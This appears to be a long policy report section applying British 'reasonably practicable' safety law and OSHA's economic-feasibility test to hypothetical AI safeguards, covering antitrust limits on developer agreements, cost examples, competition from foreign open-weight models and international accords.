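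The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks to the public. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that do not sign have the same duties under the Act. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the code, each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, justifies them to regulators, and must not go ahead unless its model meets them. Safety measures should be proportionate to the risk, and smaller companies may comply in simpler ways. The code does not excuse a developer from adopting a safeguard because it would reduce the developer's profits or the industry's. Like the British duty, the code leaves the first judgment to the company, but it has no formula for deciding when a cost is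 too high.

OpenAI has since asked for something stricter, namely limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for these limits in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026. Developers would need safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help judge when a model reaches a threshold.

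According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI said its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a developer holding back alone can fall behind. The Senate committee made a similar point about employers in 1970. The proposal did not specify the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass it, so it is too early to say what the checks would cost.

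### What antitrust law allows

Developers might try to solve the problem by private agreement. In September 2026, Altman said the industry needed to put competition aside to deal with safety and hinted at a coordinated plan, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*. OpenAI has also said it will work with other developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support. But an agreement to slow down could face an antitrust challenge, as the Free Press Journal noted in *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*.

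Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, without examining their effects in detail. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement between AI developers to delay new models would be legally risky, even if they want to prevent an accident, because it limits what they offer customers.

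Competitors may not be able to defend an agreement under antitrust law by arguing that it improves safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and any exceptions are up to Congress. AI developers would be making much the same argument if they defended an agreement to wait by saying that competition was making them careless.

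Courts have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors, because companies can also agree to protect the public less. In 1969 the US government accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. If AI developers agreed on a common safeguard, they could also be agreeing not to go beyond it.

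An agreement carries less antitrust risk if it leaves each company free to decide when to release its models. Developers can usually share research on containment or write a common testing standard, provided they don't use the collaboration to exclude a competitor or limit output. They can also lobby together for a law, a practice the Supreme Court has protected since the 1960s. Companies can ask the Department of Justice in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but a favorable answer does not prevent a private lawsuit.

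Encouragement from the White House would not be a complete defense either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus gasoline to support prices, and argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity without authority from Congress. Hiring auditors under the accord should raise few antitrust problems, since it hardly restrains competition. A pledge to postpone the next generation of models would be more open to challenge. If Congress imposed the same delay by statute, obeying it would not be an agreement between competitors.

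## One AI safeguard judged under both tests

A legislature that required AI developers to adopt a safeguard would have to decide how much weight to give its cost. People who write about AI have borrowed much from British safety law on this question and almost nothing from OSHA.

### Who wants which test

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes the most direct case for the British test. It discusses safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their frameworks. Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers tend to build the argument around a finished model in which they can't find faults. They want developers to justify their training decisions, just as engineers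 would justify the decisions throughout an aircraft engine's design that make it safe.

They turn to reasonable practicability because risk assessors usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity. An existential catastrophe would seem infinitely severe, so a model with even a negligible chance of causing one would seem infinitely risky. Under the British test, a developer might still release the model once the cost of further precautions was grossly disproportionate to the improvement in safety.

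This probably doesn't remove the difficulty. If the harm is infinite, any precaution that makes it slightly less likely has an infinite benefit, and no finite cost can be disproportionate to that. Someone has to put a finite value on the catastrophe first, and then ordinary cost-benefit analysis can handle it too.

Other writers have reached similar positions with different arguments. Fraser and Bello y Villarino, who favor a test of reasonableness, want regulators and the people affected to help decide which risks are acceptable, because the decision is partly a value judgment. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues for a wider duty of care for frontier developers and draws on an American case from 1932. Two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that they could have avoided if they had carried working radios to receive the forecast. The court held the tugs' owner liable even though few owners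 supplied radios. An AI developer could likewise expect a court to reject the defense that its rivals also omit a safeguard.

British law already covers some uses of AI. HSE expects employers to assess the risks of AI that affects health and safety at work and to reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. Its statement on AI does not mention the training of frontier models.

Supporters of a binding standard for all developers have made several proposals. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) called for common safety standards, and for registration and reporting to let regulators see what developers were doing. *Certified Safe* (2024) examined a system in which developers would need official approval before building or releasing the riskiest models. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants Britain to license frontier developers and let only those that meet safety requirements proceed. Anthropic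 has proposed a law that would make every large developer write its own safety framework and follow it before deploying a model, with an exemption for small companies. Safeguards could therefore differ between developers under this law.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) compares specific rules with safety cases. Rules give developers more legal certainty, and demonstrating compliance with them often costs less. But regulators usually know less than developers about which safeguards work, companies may find rulemaking easier to lobby, and developers have little reason to do more than the rules require. A safety case makes the developer responsible for finding adequate safeguards, but reviewing one is subjective, so a weak case may pass. This subjectivity also matters for competition, because two rivals could propose the same safeguard and get different answers from different reviewers.

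None of these proposals uses OSHA's test of economic feasibility, and nobody seems to have applied it to frontier AI, so the application that follows is this report's own.

### The basic case

In a hypothetical industry, five AI developers each have revenue of £5 billion a year. Each developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people. A safeguard would halve that chance and cost each developer £80 million a year.

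On average, one developer's accident would kill ten people a year, so its safeguard prevents five deaths a year. At £2 million for each death prevented, the benefit is £10 million. The £2 million is a round figure, about double HSE's 2001 benchmark, to allow for inflation and higher incomes. According to HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, such values cover both the loss of life and financial costs such as lost output. With a disproportion factor of 10, a developer would have to pay up to £100 million. It must therefore buy the safeguard, which costs eight times the value of the harm it prevents.

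The result depends on the factor, which depends on how HSE looks at the danger. If the accident could strike anyone in a country of 60 million people, each person's risk of death from one developer is about 1 in 6 million a year. British nuclear practice treats a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). If HSE looks at the danger this way, the factor might be only 1 or 2, and the developer could refuse to pay £80 million.

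But inspectors must also consider societal risk, the chance that many people will die at once. HSE suggested in 2001 that an accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if it was more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. The imaginary accident is five times as likely and would kill 200 times as many people. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an HSE note for inspectors of major hazards such as chemical plants, tells them to require a measure if either kind of risk justifies it. The note sets the factor at 10 or more for risks on the edge of intolerable, so 10 is, if anything, low for this accident.

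Beyond that edge, HSE's policy is that cost is normally no excuse. The safeguard would reduce the chance only to 1 in 2,000, so a strict inspector might say that the developers should stop altogether. The rest of the example therefore assumes that ministers have decided to tolerate the risk. OSHA has no comparable limit on risk, and in its chromium standard it accepted a serious remaining risk of cancer because it judged a lower exposure limit infeasible.

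An AI regulator using OSHA's test would first show that the risk was significant. The five developers together would cause an average of 50 deaths a year. Over 45 years, the period OSHA used for chromium, each of the 60 million people would face about a 1 in 27,000 chance of dying. That is much lower than the 1 in 1,000 risk that Justice Stevens thought might well be significant, although far more people would die than from many workplace hazards. OSHA's way of measuring risk suits hazards that put each member of a small group of workers at high risk. A legislature that copied it for AI should probably tell the regulator to count total deaths as well.

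If the regulator got past that stage, it would compare costs with revenue. The £80 million is 1.6% of revenue, above OSHA's 1% screening level, so the regulator would have to look more closely. If each developer makes a profit of £500 million, the safeguard would take 16% of it at current prices. But all five developers have the same new cost, so each could raise its prices by 1.6%, which would add 32 pence to a £20 subscription. Few customers would leave over that. If no developer closed, all five would still be competing, and the regulator could impose the safeguard.

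### Richer and poorer developers

The two tests give the same result in the basic case but different results when the cost or the industry's wealth changes. The chance of an accident is the same in every row below.

| Annual cost to each developer | Each developer's revenue | British test | Industry-wide test |
|---|---|---|---|
| £80 million | £5 billion | Developers must pay | Regulator may impose it |
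| £1 billion | £5 billion | Developers may refuse | Regulator probably may not impose it |
| £1 billion | £50 billion | Developers may refuse | Regulator may impose it |
| £8 million | £50 million, with no profit | Developers must pay | Regulator probably may not impose it |

A safeguard costing £1 billion is ten times the British limit, so any developer may refuse it, however rich. Under the American test, the result depends on the developer's finances. A developer with revenue of £5 billion would have to raise its prices by 20% to recover the money, and many customers might stop buying. A developer with revenue of £50 billion and a profit of £15 billion would need to raise them by only 2%. If it didn't raise them at all, the safeguard would take less than 7% of its profit.

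The five rich developers would then spend £5 billion a year to prevent 25 deaths, or £200 million per death. This is the overregulation that Masur and Posner object to. The spending looks less extravagant to anyone who suspects the true chance of an accident is much higher than 1 in 1,000.

In the last row, the developers have little revenue and no profit, and their customers would go back to ordinary software if prices rose. An AI industry might look like this early on, because a model can be dangerous before it makes money. The safeguard costs £8 million and prevents harm worth £10 million, so the British test would require it even with a factor of 1. But the safeguard would cost 16% of the developers' revenue and might close most of them, which would make it infeasible under OSHA's test.

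The ingot makers could at least give their workers respirators while OSHA reconsidered whether the companies could afford the lead standard. The public has no equivalent protection against an AI accident, so if a regulator found the safeguard infeasible and could not find a cheaper one, everyone would stay exposed.

### One developer close to failure

Suppose one of the five developers in the basic case is losing money, and spending another £80 million a year would put it out of business. That makes no difference under the British test. A slide from ASEMS (2019), the Ministry of Defence's safety management system for military equipment, repeats HSE's rule that the duty holder's size and financial position do not count.

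A small developer might still be able to refuse the safeguard because its model was less dangerous, whatever its finances. If the model was less capable and an accident was only one-tenth as likely, the most the developer would have to pay would be £10 million.

Under the industry-wide test, the result depends heavily on the failing developer's market share. A developer with 2% of the industry's sales is the kind of marginal firm whose closure the D.C. Circuit was prepared to accept in the lead case, but the closure of one with a fifth of the sales would leave only four competitors.

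Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. Five equal firms score 2,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. In an industry of 100 equal firms, one closure would raise the score only from 100 to about 101. American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800, and they worry about mergers that add more than 100 points in such a market. The agencies' merger guidelines do not bind OSHA, but a regulator would struggle to argue that an increase of 500 did not alter the industry's competitive structure.

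A new developer would probably not replace the lost one quickly. *Certified Safe* put the investment needed to train a frontier model at around $100 million in 2024 and rising, which is too much for most firms. However, the failing developer's staff, computers and models would still be there. The industry would still have five competitors if a newcomer bought them, but only four if one of the remaining developers did.

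This gives each of the five developers a reason to exaggerate its difficulties, and a regulator would have to examine a developer's accounts before dismissing its warning. With so few firms, the industry-wide test loses much of its advantage over judging each firm separately.

Giving the developers more time might help, as it did in the lead case. But a longer deadline for the weak developer alone would let it take customers from the other four, and a longer deadline for all five would leave the public exposed for longer. If a developer closed, that might also remove one of the five sources of accidents, unless its customers just used the remaining models more. Under OSHA's test, a closure counts only as a harm to the industry.

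### A six-week delay

Suppose the safeguard is six extra weeks of testing before a developer's main release each year. The testing itself costs very little, but the new model would have earned £10 million a week after running costs.

UKOPA's checklist distinguishes between production a company loses during a delay and production it only defers. If every later model also comes out six weeks late, each one stays on sale for as long as before, and the developer earns the same money later. At 3.5% interest, deferring a year's earnings of £520 million by six weeks costs about £2 million. If the next model arrives on its original date, however, the developer permanently loses six weeks of earnings, or £60 million. Both figures are below the £100 million limit, so the developer must do the testing.

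Customers also lose six weeks' use of a better model. UKOPA's checklist includes only the duty holder's own costs, so this loss would not help the developer's defense. An economist would count it, and for a model that sped up medical research, it could be the largest loss.

The developer's rivals may not wait, though. If impatient customers switch to them and the developer loses another £90 million, its total loss reaches £150 million, which is over the limit. Whether it has to do the testing then depends on whether a court counts that £90 million. HSE's principles suggest that the court should not, but the developer's lawyers could still argue that it should.

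A rule that makes all five developers wait removes this argument. No developer could then win customers by releasing a model early, so each would lose at most £60 million, or 1.2% of its revenue. That is slightly above OSHA's screening level, but the developers could almost certainly afford it.

The design of the rule still affects who gains. A developer that already tests its models for six weeks loses nothing, which seems fair. If each model must wait six weeks after it is ready, the leading developer stays ahead. But if the regulator bans all releases before a certain date, a developer a month behind can catch up while the leader waits, and the leader will have good reason to complain.

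### When a rival has already released a similar model

Suppose one of the five developers has already released a similar model without the safeguard, and a second is deciding whether to buy the safeguard. If the danger is that the second developer will lose control of its own model, the safeguard still prevents five deaths a year despite the rival's release, and the developer must still pay up to £100 million for it.

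The calculation changes if the danger is misuse. Suppose nine-tenths of the people the safeguard would stop can use an unprotected model instead. The safeguard then prevents half a death a year, worth £1 million, and the British limit falls to £10 million, so the developer would not have to spend £80 million.

Every other developer can make the same calculation as long as its rivals' models remain unprotected. But if all five adopted the safeguard, nobody could switch to an unprotected model, and the safeguards would together prevent 25 deaths a year. Under the British test, a single company running all five models would have to pay up to £500 million to prevent those deaths, and the five safeguards cost £400 million. So a court that judges the developers separately could excuse all of them from a safeguard that it would require if they were one company. A regulator writing a common rule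 would avoid this mistake by considering all five together.

The answer also depends on the order in which developers adopt the safeguard. If four adopted it, they would prevent only two deaths a year between them, because most of the people they stopped would turn to the fifth. If the fifth then adopted it, that would prevent the other 23, so the fifth would have to pay up to £460 million for it. It is therefore hardest to get the first few developers to act. HSE could do so by recognizing the safeguard as good practice, which each developer would then have to follow regardless of its own calculation.

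HSE's guidance on major hazards contains another possible answer. A precaution sometimes moves a risk from one group of people to another, as when a plant stores a chemical in drums instead of a tank, which endangers the workers who handle the drums. HSE subtracts the added risk from the precaution's benefit, but only the part the duty holder controls. An inspector could argue that a developer does not control its rival's model, so it cannot subtract the harm to people who would use that model instead. On this reading, the safeguard still counts as preventing five deaths and the developer must buy it. This would stretch guidance meant for chemical plants, and a court could accept either the inspector's argument or the developer's reply that the safeguard would not make those people any safer.

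A developer that already has the safeguard would find it harder to drop. HSE says that relaxing a control should be exceptional. Its examples are new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than previously thought and a large fall in the number of people at risk, and a rival's carelessness is neither of these. OpenAI's clause on marginal risk therefore gives the company more freedom than a British inspector probably would.

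### Developers that run at a loss

The imaginary developers in the basic case made a steady profit, but real ones may not. Suppose each still has revenue of £5 billion but loses £200 million a year before paying for any safeguard. The safeguard's £80 million cost is still 1.6% of revenue, so OSHA's revenue check works as before. The profit check gives no sensible result, because there is no profit to take 10% of.

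The result would also depend on when the regulator assessed the company, since a fast-growing company can make a profit in one quarter and a loss in the next. A regulator could normally deal with one odd quarter by averaging several years, but if a developer's revenue had doubled each year to reach £5 billion, its three-year average would be only about £2.9 billion, far below its current revenue. The result would depend just as much on the measure used, since a company can report a large net loss because of an accounting charge that has little to do with whether it could pay for a safeguard.

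Suppose the developers lose money mainly because they spend so much on computing, partly to keep up with one another. If a regulator treated those losses as proof that they could not afford a safeguard, the developers would have a legal excuse to leave it out because of the same competition that already discourages safeguards.

The ingot makers also had losses, which the D.C. Circuit took seriously, but firms had been leaving that business for decades. A developer whose investors are willing to pay for rapid growth is in a much stronger position. A regulator would learn more by comparing the safeguard's cost with what developers spend on computing and by asking whether they could still raise money. The Research Triangle Institute asked a similar question about cotton mills in the 1970s. The weakness of this approach is that investors can change their minds quickly, so a safeguard that looked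 affordable one year might not be the next.

### An accident nobody can estimate

A more serious weakness of the British calculation is that it depends on a probability nobody knows. With the basic case's 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident, the limit was £100 million. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the limit falls to £10 million and the developer may refuse the safeguard. If it is 1 in 100, the limit rises to £1 billion, which is only just enough to include the most expensive safeguard in the table.

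Errors of this size are quite possible. HSE warns that estimates of how often a major accident will happen can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, even in industries with long accident records. Ziosi and colleagues find that the relevant historical data does not exist for a loss of control over an AI model. They also find that developers rarely express acceptable risk as a probability of harm. Most rely on capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model can do certain things, and developers apply these thresholds differently. If a court asked for the numbers used in the British test, the developer might never have tried to estimate them.

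HSE has a precautionary rule for such cases. It applies if there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote, and the evidence is too uncertain to rule out a precaution by comparing costs and benefits. HSE then expects the company to take measures that seem reasonable at first sight. For a company with revenue of £5 billion, an £80 million safeguard would probably qualify, but a £1 billion one is a harder case. An inspector would have to decide with little help from a comparison of costs and benefits, and might end up considering what the company could afford, which HSE is not supposed to do.

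The burden of proof also helps the public. A developer that wants to refuse the safeguard has to show that the chance is nearer 1 in 10,000 than 1 in 1,000, which would be difficult without evidence. MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) is a nonprofit that thinks superintelligent AI would most likely lead to disaster. Its paper *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* challenges AI companies to publish the figures behind any belief that the chance of catastrophe is acceptably low. A developer would find that challenge harder to ignore if it were on trial in Britain.

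The industry-wide test depends less on the estimated chance of an accident. Once a regulator has shown that the risk is significant and that the safeguard would reduce it substantially, it can require the £80 million safeguard whether that chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, because the developers' finances are the same in both cases. At 1 in 10,000, the regulator might not be able to show that the risk is significant, since each person's chance of dying over 45 years would be only about 1 in 270,000. An American regulator would also have to prove its case itself, probably with information that only the developers had.

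## Rivals whom the rule does not reach

All five developers in the last example were under the same regulator. Real developers also compete with companies abroad, which raises the hardest objection to the industry-wide test. In the two-firm example, each firm avoids losing 3 in sales only because the rule binds the other firm too. If the rival is in a country where the rule does not apply, only the domestic firm pays to comply, and its earnings fall from 10 to 5.

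### Foreign competition in the OSHA cases

The D.C. Circuit saw this problem in its 1974 asbestos decision, which let OSHA consider whether a standard would leave an industry unable to compete with imports. Industry witnesses had predicted that the asbestos limit would do this. The court did not say how much business an industry would have to lose, and it sent the deadline back to OSHA for other reasons.

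The forecast that cotton mills could raise their prices relied partly on trade agreements that limited textile imports, but OSHA did not control trade policy. The international system of textile quotas ended in 2005, but the mills still had to meet the dust limit.

The makers of lead chemicals raised the issue most directly when they challenged the lead standard. About 85% of their product left the plant in bulk, from automated equipment that could capture the dust. Workers packed the other 15% by hand, in bags and drums filled to each customer's exact weight, and this was one of the jobs where dust was hardest to control. OSHA suggested automating more of the packing or shipping more of the product in bulk. The industry replied that customers who wanted special packages would buy them from foreign producers, and that OSHA could regulate ventilation but not a company's marketing strategy.

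The D.C. Circuit rejected these arguments in 1991. OSHA had not ordered anyone to stop selling special packages. A plant could ventilate its packing stations or install machines that measured to within 0.25%, and workers could wear respirators for the few jobs where nothing else would control exposure. The court added that OSHA could have required a switch to bulk packaging, because the Act lets the agency force changes in technology.

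The court accepted that losing customers to foreign producers was a legitimate economic objection. In a footnote, it said OSHA had to determine whether such a loss would threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure. But the court found too little evidence that losing even the whole 15% would endanger the industry.

The American test therefore counts sales lost to foreign rivals, unlike sales lost to domestic ones, but only as a possible threat to the whole industry. A manufacturer that loses 15% of its sales gets no relief if the industry can survive. Although OSHA formally has to prove feasibility, an industry that wants to win on this point needs good evidence of how many customers it would lose and how that loss would affect it.

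Copper recyclers were more exposed to foreign competition. The United States had once exported small amounts of copper, but imports had grown to between 15% and 20% of the copper it used. The recyclers could not raise their prices, and they could not pay less for scrap because dealers would have exported it. The largest producer among them had already closed, and their trade association blamed the old lead limit. It said the company had spent $12 million trying to comply and had committed another $13 million without expecting to succeed. OSHA pointed out that the company had also faced depressed conditions and growing competition from imports and substitutes. The court thought OSHA could reasonably blame those pressures.

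This reasoning works against an industry that faces foreign competition, because the more business it is losing to imports, the more easily a regulator can say that imports, not the new rule, will close its plants.

These decisions also ignored what would happen abroad. If a foreign plant packed the lead chemicals instead, its workers would breathe the dust, perhaps under a much weaker limit. OSHA's responsibility is to American workers, so it could still count the standard as a success. An AI regulator could not count its rule as a success if work moved to a less careful foreign developer, because a cyberattack or an escaped model could still harm people in the regulator's country.

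### Workplace rules and market rules

OSHA's standards apply to American workplaces, so a foreign manufacturer can make a product in conditions that would be illegal in the United States and then sell it there. A rule about the product itself also covers imports. The limits on car exhaust that the D.C. Circuit considered in 1973 applied to imported cars, so a foreign carmaker could not win customers in the United States by leaving out the pollution controls.

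AI safeguards can take either form. A rule about monitoring models during training resembles a workplace standard, since it binds only the developers that train models in the country. A rule against offering customers an untested model resembles the exhaust limits. The European Union's AI Act works this way, covering developers that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those developers are based.

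A market rule works reasonably well against a foreign company that runs a model on its own servers and charges customers to use it. It works much less well against an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights (the numbers set during training). Anyone who downloads the weights can alter the model and run it on their own computers, and customs officers have no shipment to stop.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee published a joint report on Chinese models of this kind. They compared the models with telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress funded a $5 billion program to remove that equipment from American networks. Models are harder to find than radios on cell towers, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where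 it came from. The committees also warned that people can strip out an open model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

American companies already use these models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, have used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and inventory. The committees say the models appeal to companies because they are cheap, easy to customize and good enough.

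A regulator could probably stop most large companies from using models that lack a required safeguard, because they have auditors, contracts and a reputation to protect. But it could not stop a criminal from downloading such a model. The committees describe a fall 2026 attack on several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A market rule may therefore protect domestic developers' sales much better than it protects the public from misuse.

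### How far behind the foreign models are

The strength of the objection depends partly on how good the foreign models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on an index of test scores from the firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available proprietary model reached the same score.

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337 on an index that Anthropic's latest model led with 368. One of Anthropic's models had reached 337 points 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

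The gap grows every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Moonshot had announced the model 12 days earlier, so its own technology was probably less than 64 days behind the frontier. But as Raschka points out, other companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other estimates of the gap are longer. Epoch AI, a research institute, averaged the gap on its own capability index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI, Barry looked only at skills relevant to cyberattacks. *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private questions.

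| What the estimate compares | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| Overall scores on December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Overall scores, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months |
| Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months |

The last two rows may differ because developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on public benchmark questions. If so, scores on those benchmarks make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

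The House committees said that the United States could no longer assume a safe six-month lead, particularly in cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's report that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview, an American model, had been judged too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. Barry found a similar lag of six or seven months for a Zhipu model on another measure. The committees' example is alarming mainly because of what the model can do. If a model is too dangerous to release, a five-month lead gives people only five months to prepare for a similar model that anyone can download.

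### Whether strict rules defeat themselves

Opponents of strict domestic rules can argue that customers will move to less careful foreign developers, which will have more money for the next model. The regulator would have less influence over the technology, and the public would be no safer. Chinese developers also have advantages that an ordinary manufacturer might not. According to the House committees, state investment funds and subsidized computing help them sustain heavy losses while charging low prices. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert whom Smalley interviewed, expects companies and utilities to ignore safety in favor of a lower initial cost.

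This argument is weak when the safeguard is cheap. Mozilla found that the best open-weight model cost about 60% as much as the leading closed one, so the closed model cost about 1.67 times as much. In the basic case from the last section, a developer had to raise its prices by 1.6% to pay for an £80 million safeguard, which would bring the closed model to about 1.69 times the price of the open one. A customer who had accepted the original difference would be unlikely to leave over that increase. The argument is stronger for the £1 billion safeguard, because a 20% price rise would make the closed model twice as expensive as the open one.

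Delay is more dangerous than a small increase in price. If a developer with a 93-day lead delays releasing its models by six weeks, the lead falls to 51 days. The lead stays at 51 days if the developer keeps working on later models during the tests. If it instead waits for each round of testing to finish before it continues, the delays add up, and the third would put the rival 33 days ahead. A single six-month pause would put the rival about three months ahead.

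These figures assume that the rival can keep its pace while the leader waits. The House committees gave some reason to doubt this when they reported that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from leading American models and reproduce their abilities. A developer that learns from the leader's models would probably slow down too if the leader stopped releasing better ones. But the committees were arguing for penalties for this copying, and nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much of their progress depends on it.

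Foreign developers may also adopt some safeguards on their own. Although no American rule required it to, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi's training data before publishing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). This reduced Kimi's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The loss has a commercial cost, because security firms use the same skills to find flaws in their clients' systems.

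But Moonshot's previous model had scored only 33% on the test, so anyone who downloads Kimi still gets a much better hacking tool. Moonshot could also continue to advertise Kimi as its most capable open-weight model of that size. Its decision is good evidence that a foreign developer will accept a modest safeguard against an obvious danger, but much weaker evidence about whether the developer would match a six-month pause.

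A safeguard that keeps a developer's own model under control works regardless of what Moonshot does. The claim that a strict rule achieves nothing is therefore most convincing for safeguards against misuse, and even then only once a foreign model without those safeguards is about as capable as the domestic one.

### The same plea in Britain

The British duty also has a limited reach because the 1974 Act mainly covers work in Great Britain. It does not bind a company that trains a model in Beijing. If a British developer complained of losing customers to that company, the complaint would probably carry little weight, because HSE's principles disregard a firm's ability to pay and suggest leaving lost sales out of the assessment.

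One reason for leaving out lost sales is weaker when the rival is foreign. A sale that moves between two British firms costs the British economy nothing overall, but when a sale moves to China, Britain loses the profit and perhaps some jobs. A developer's lawyer could argue that this loss should count in deciding what is reasonably practicable. HSE could answer that the law requires weighing a company's sacrifice against the danger to people, and that protecting British exports is a job for ministers.

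The developer has a better argument if the safeguard is meant to prevent misuse. In the earlier example, a rival's unprotected model reduced the number of deaths the safeguard prevented from five a year to 0.5, and the most the developer had to pay from £100 million to £10 million. HSE could avoid this problem among British developers by recognizing the safeguard as good practice, but it cannot impose that practice on a foreign developer.

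The foreign model's lag would still matter. Suppose the British developer releases one model a year and an unprotected open-weight model matches it three months later. The safeguard has its full effect for three months and a tenth of that effect for the other nine, so it prevents about 1.6 deaths over the year. At £2 million per death and a factor of 10, the developer must pay up to about £33 million, so it can refuse a safeguard that costs £80 million. If the open-weight model takes ten months to catch up, the limit rises to £85 million and the developer must buy the safeguard. Published estimates of the lag cover almost this whole range, so a court's choice between them could decide the case.

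A regulator applying the American test would meet the same difficulty earlier, because it would first have to show that its rule would substantially reduce a significant risk. That would be hard if most attackers could use a foreign model instead. If it succeeded, it would then have to consider how many customers the industry might lose to foreign rivals, a question with no clear place in the British test. It would not have to compare the value of the risk reduction with the £80 million.

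### What a regulator could do

OSHA often responds to economic pressure by giving an industry more time. It gave lead chemical makers and copper recyclers five years to comply. That helps a company that needs to modernize, but a foreign competitor will still have lower costs when the five years end. Five years is far too long for an AI rule, because an open-weight model may catch up with a new model in a few months.

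OSHA used another method that might suit AI better. When it set a limit of 75 micrograms for small foundries, it promised to reconsider it after three years, which was two years before the foundries had to comply in full. The D.C. Circuit approved of this as a check on OSHA's forecast. An AI regulator could likewise review its rule every few months, looking at the foreign models' lag and the domestic industry's market share.

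The regulator could tie the length of a delay to the lead. If testing could take at most a third of the lead, a 93-day lead would allow 31 days of testing and a ten-month lead would allow about 100. The regulator would have to decide in advance how to measure the lead, because developers would have reason to prefer the measure that made theirs look shortest.

Conditions on market access would address lost sales more directly. The House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and listing the AI components in a product so that buyers know what they are using. They also wanted an American open-weight alternative. Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

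A ban based on where a model comes from would protect American developers from competition without making them safer. To keep the advantages of a common rule, the government would have to base the restriction on a model's safeguards instead. A bank could then use a model, Chinese or American, only if it had passed the required tests. This would still equalize competition only within the United States. If an American developer earned half its revenue in other countries, its rivals could still undercut it there.

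An international agreement could cover those markets as well, but existing ones are limited. On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), published by the French president's office. The declaration, which the Dutch government also published as the Paris Declaration, says that no state or company can manage all the risks alone. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the signers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta.

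The signers promised mechanisms for shutting models down, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The agreement sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak. It therefore does little to relieve competitive pressure, since OpenAI cannot count on Google to accept the same delay under it. Google did join the White House accord, but that accord does not bind Moonshot.

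A stronger agreement could use access to its members' markets to persuade others to join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, barred its members from importing those chemicals from countries that stayed outside. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. An AI agreement could exclude developers that omitted an agreed safeguard from its members' markets. But customs officers cannot seize a downloaded model as they can a cylinder of refrigerant, so the agreement would have to control the publication of weights as well as the sale of AI services, which would require China's cooperation.
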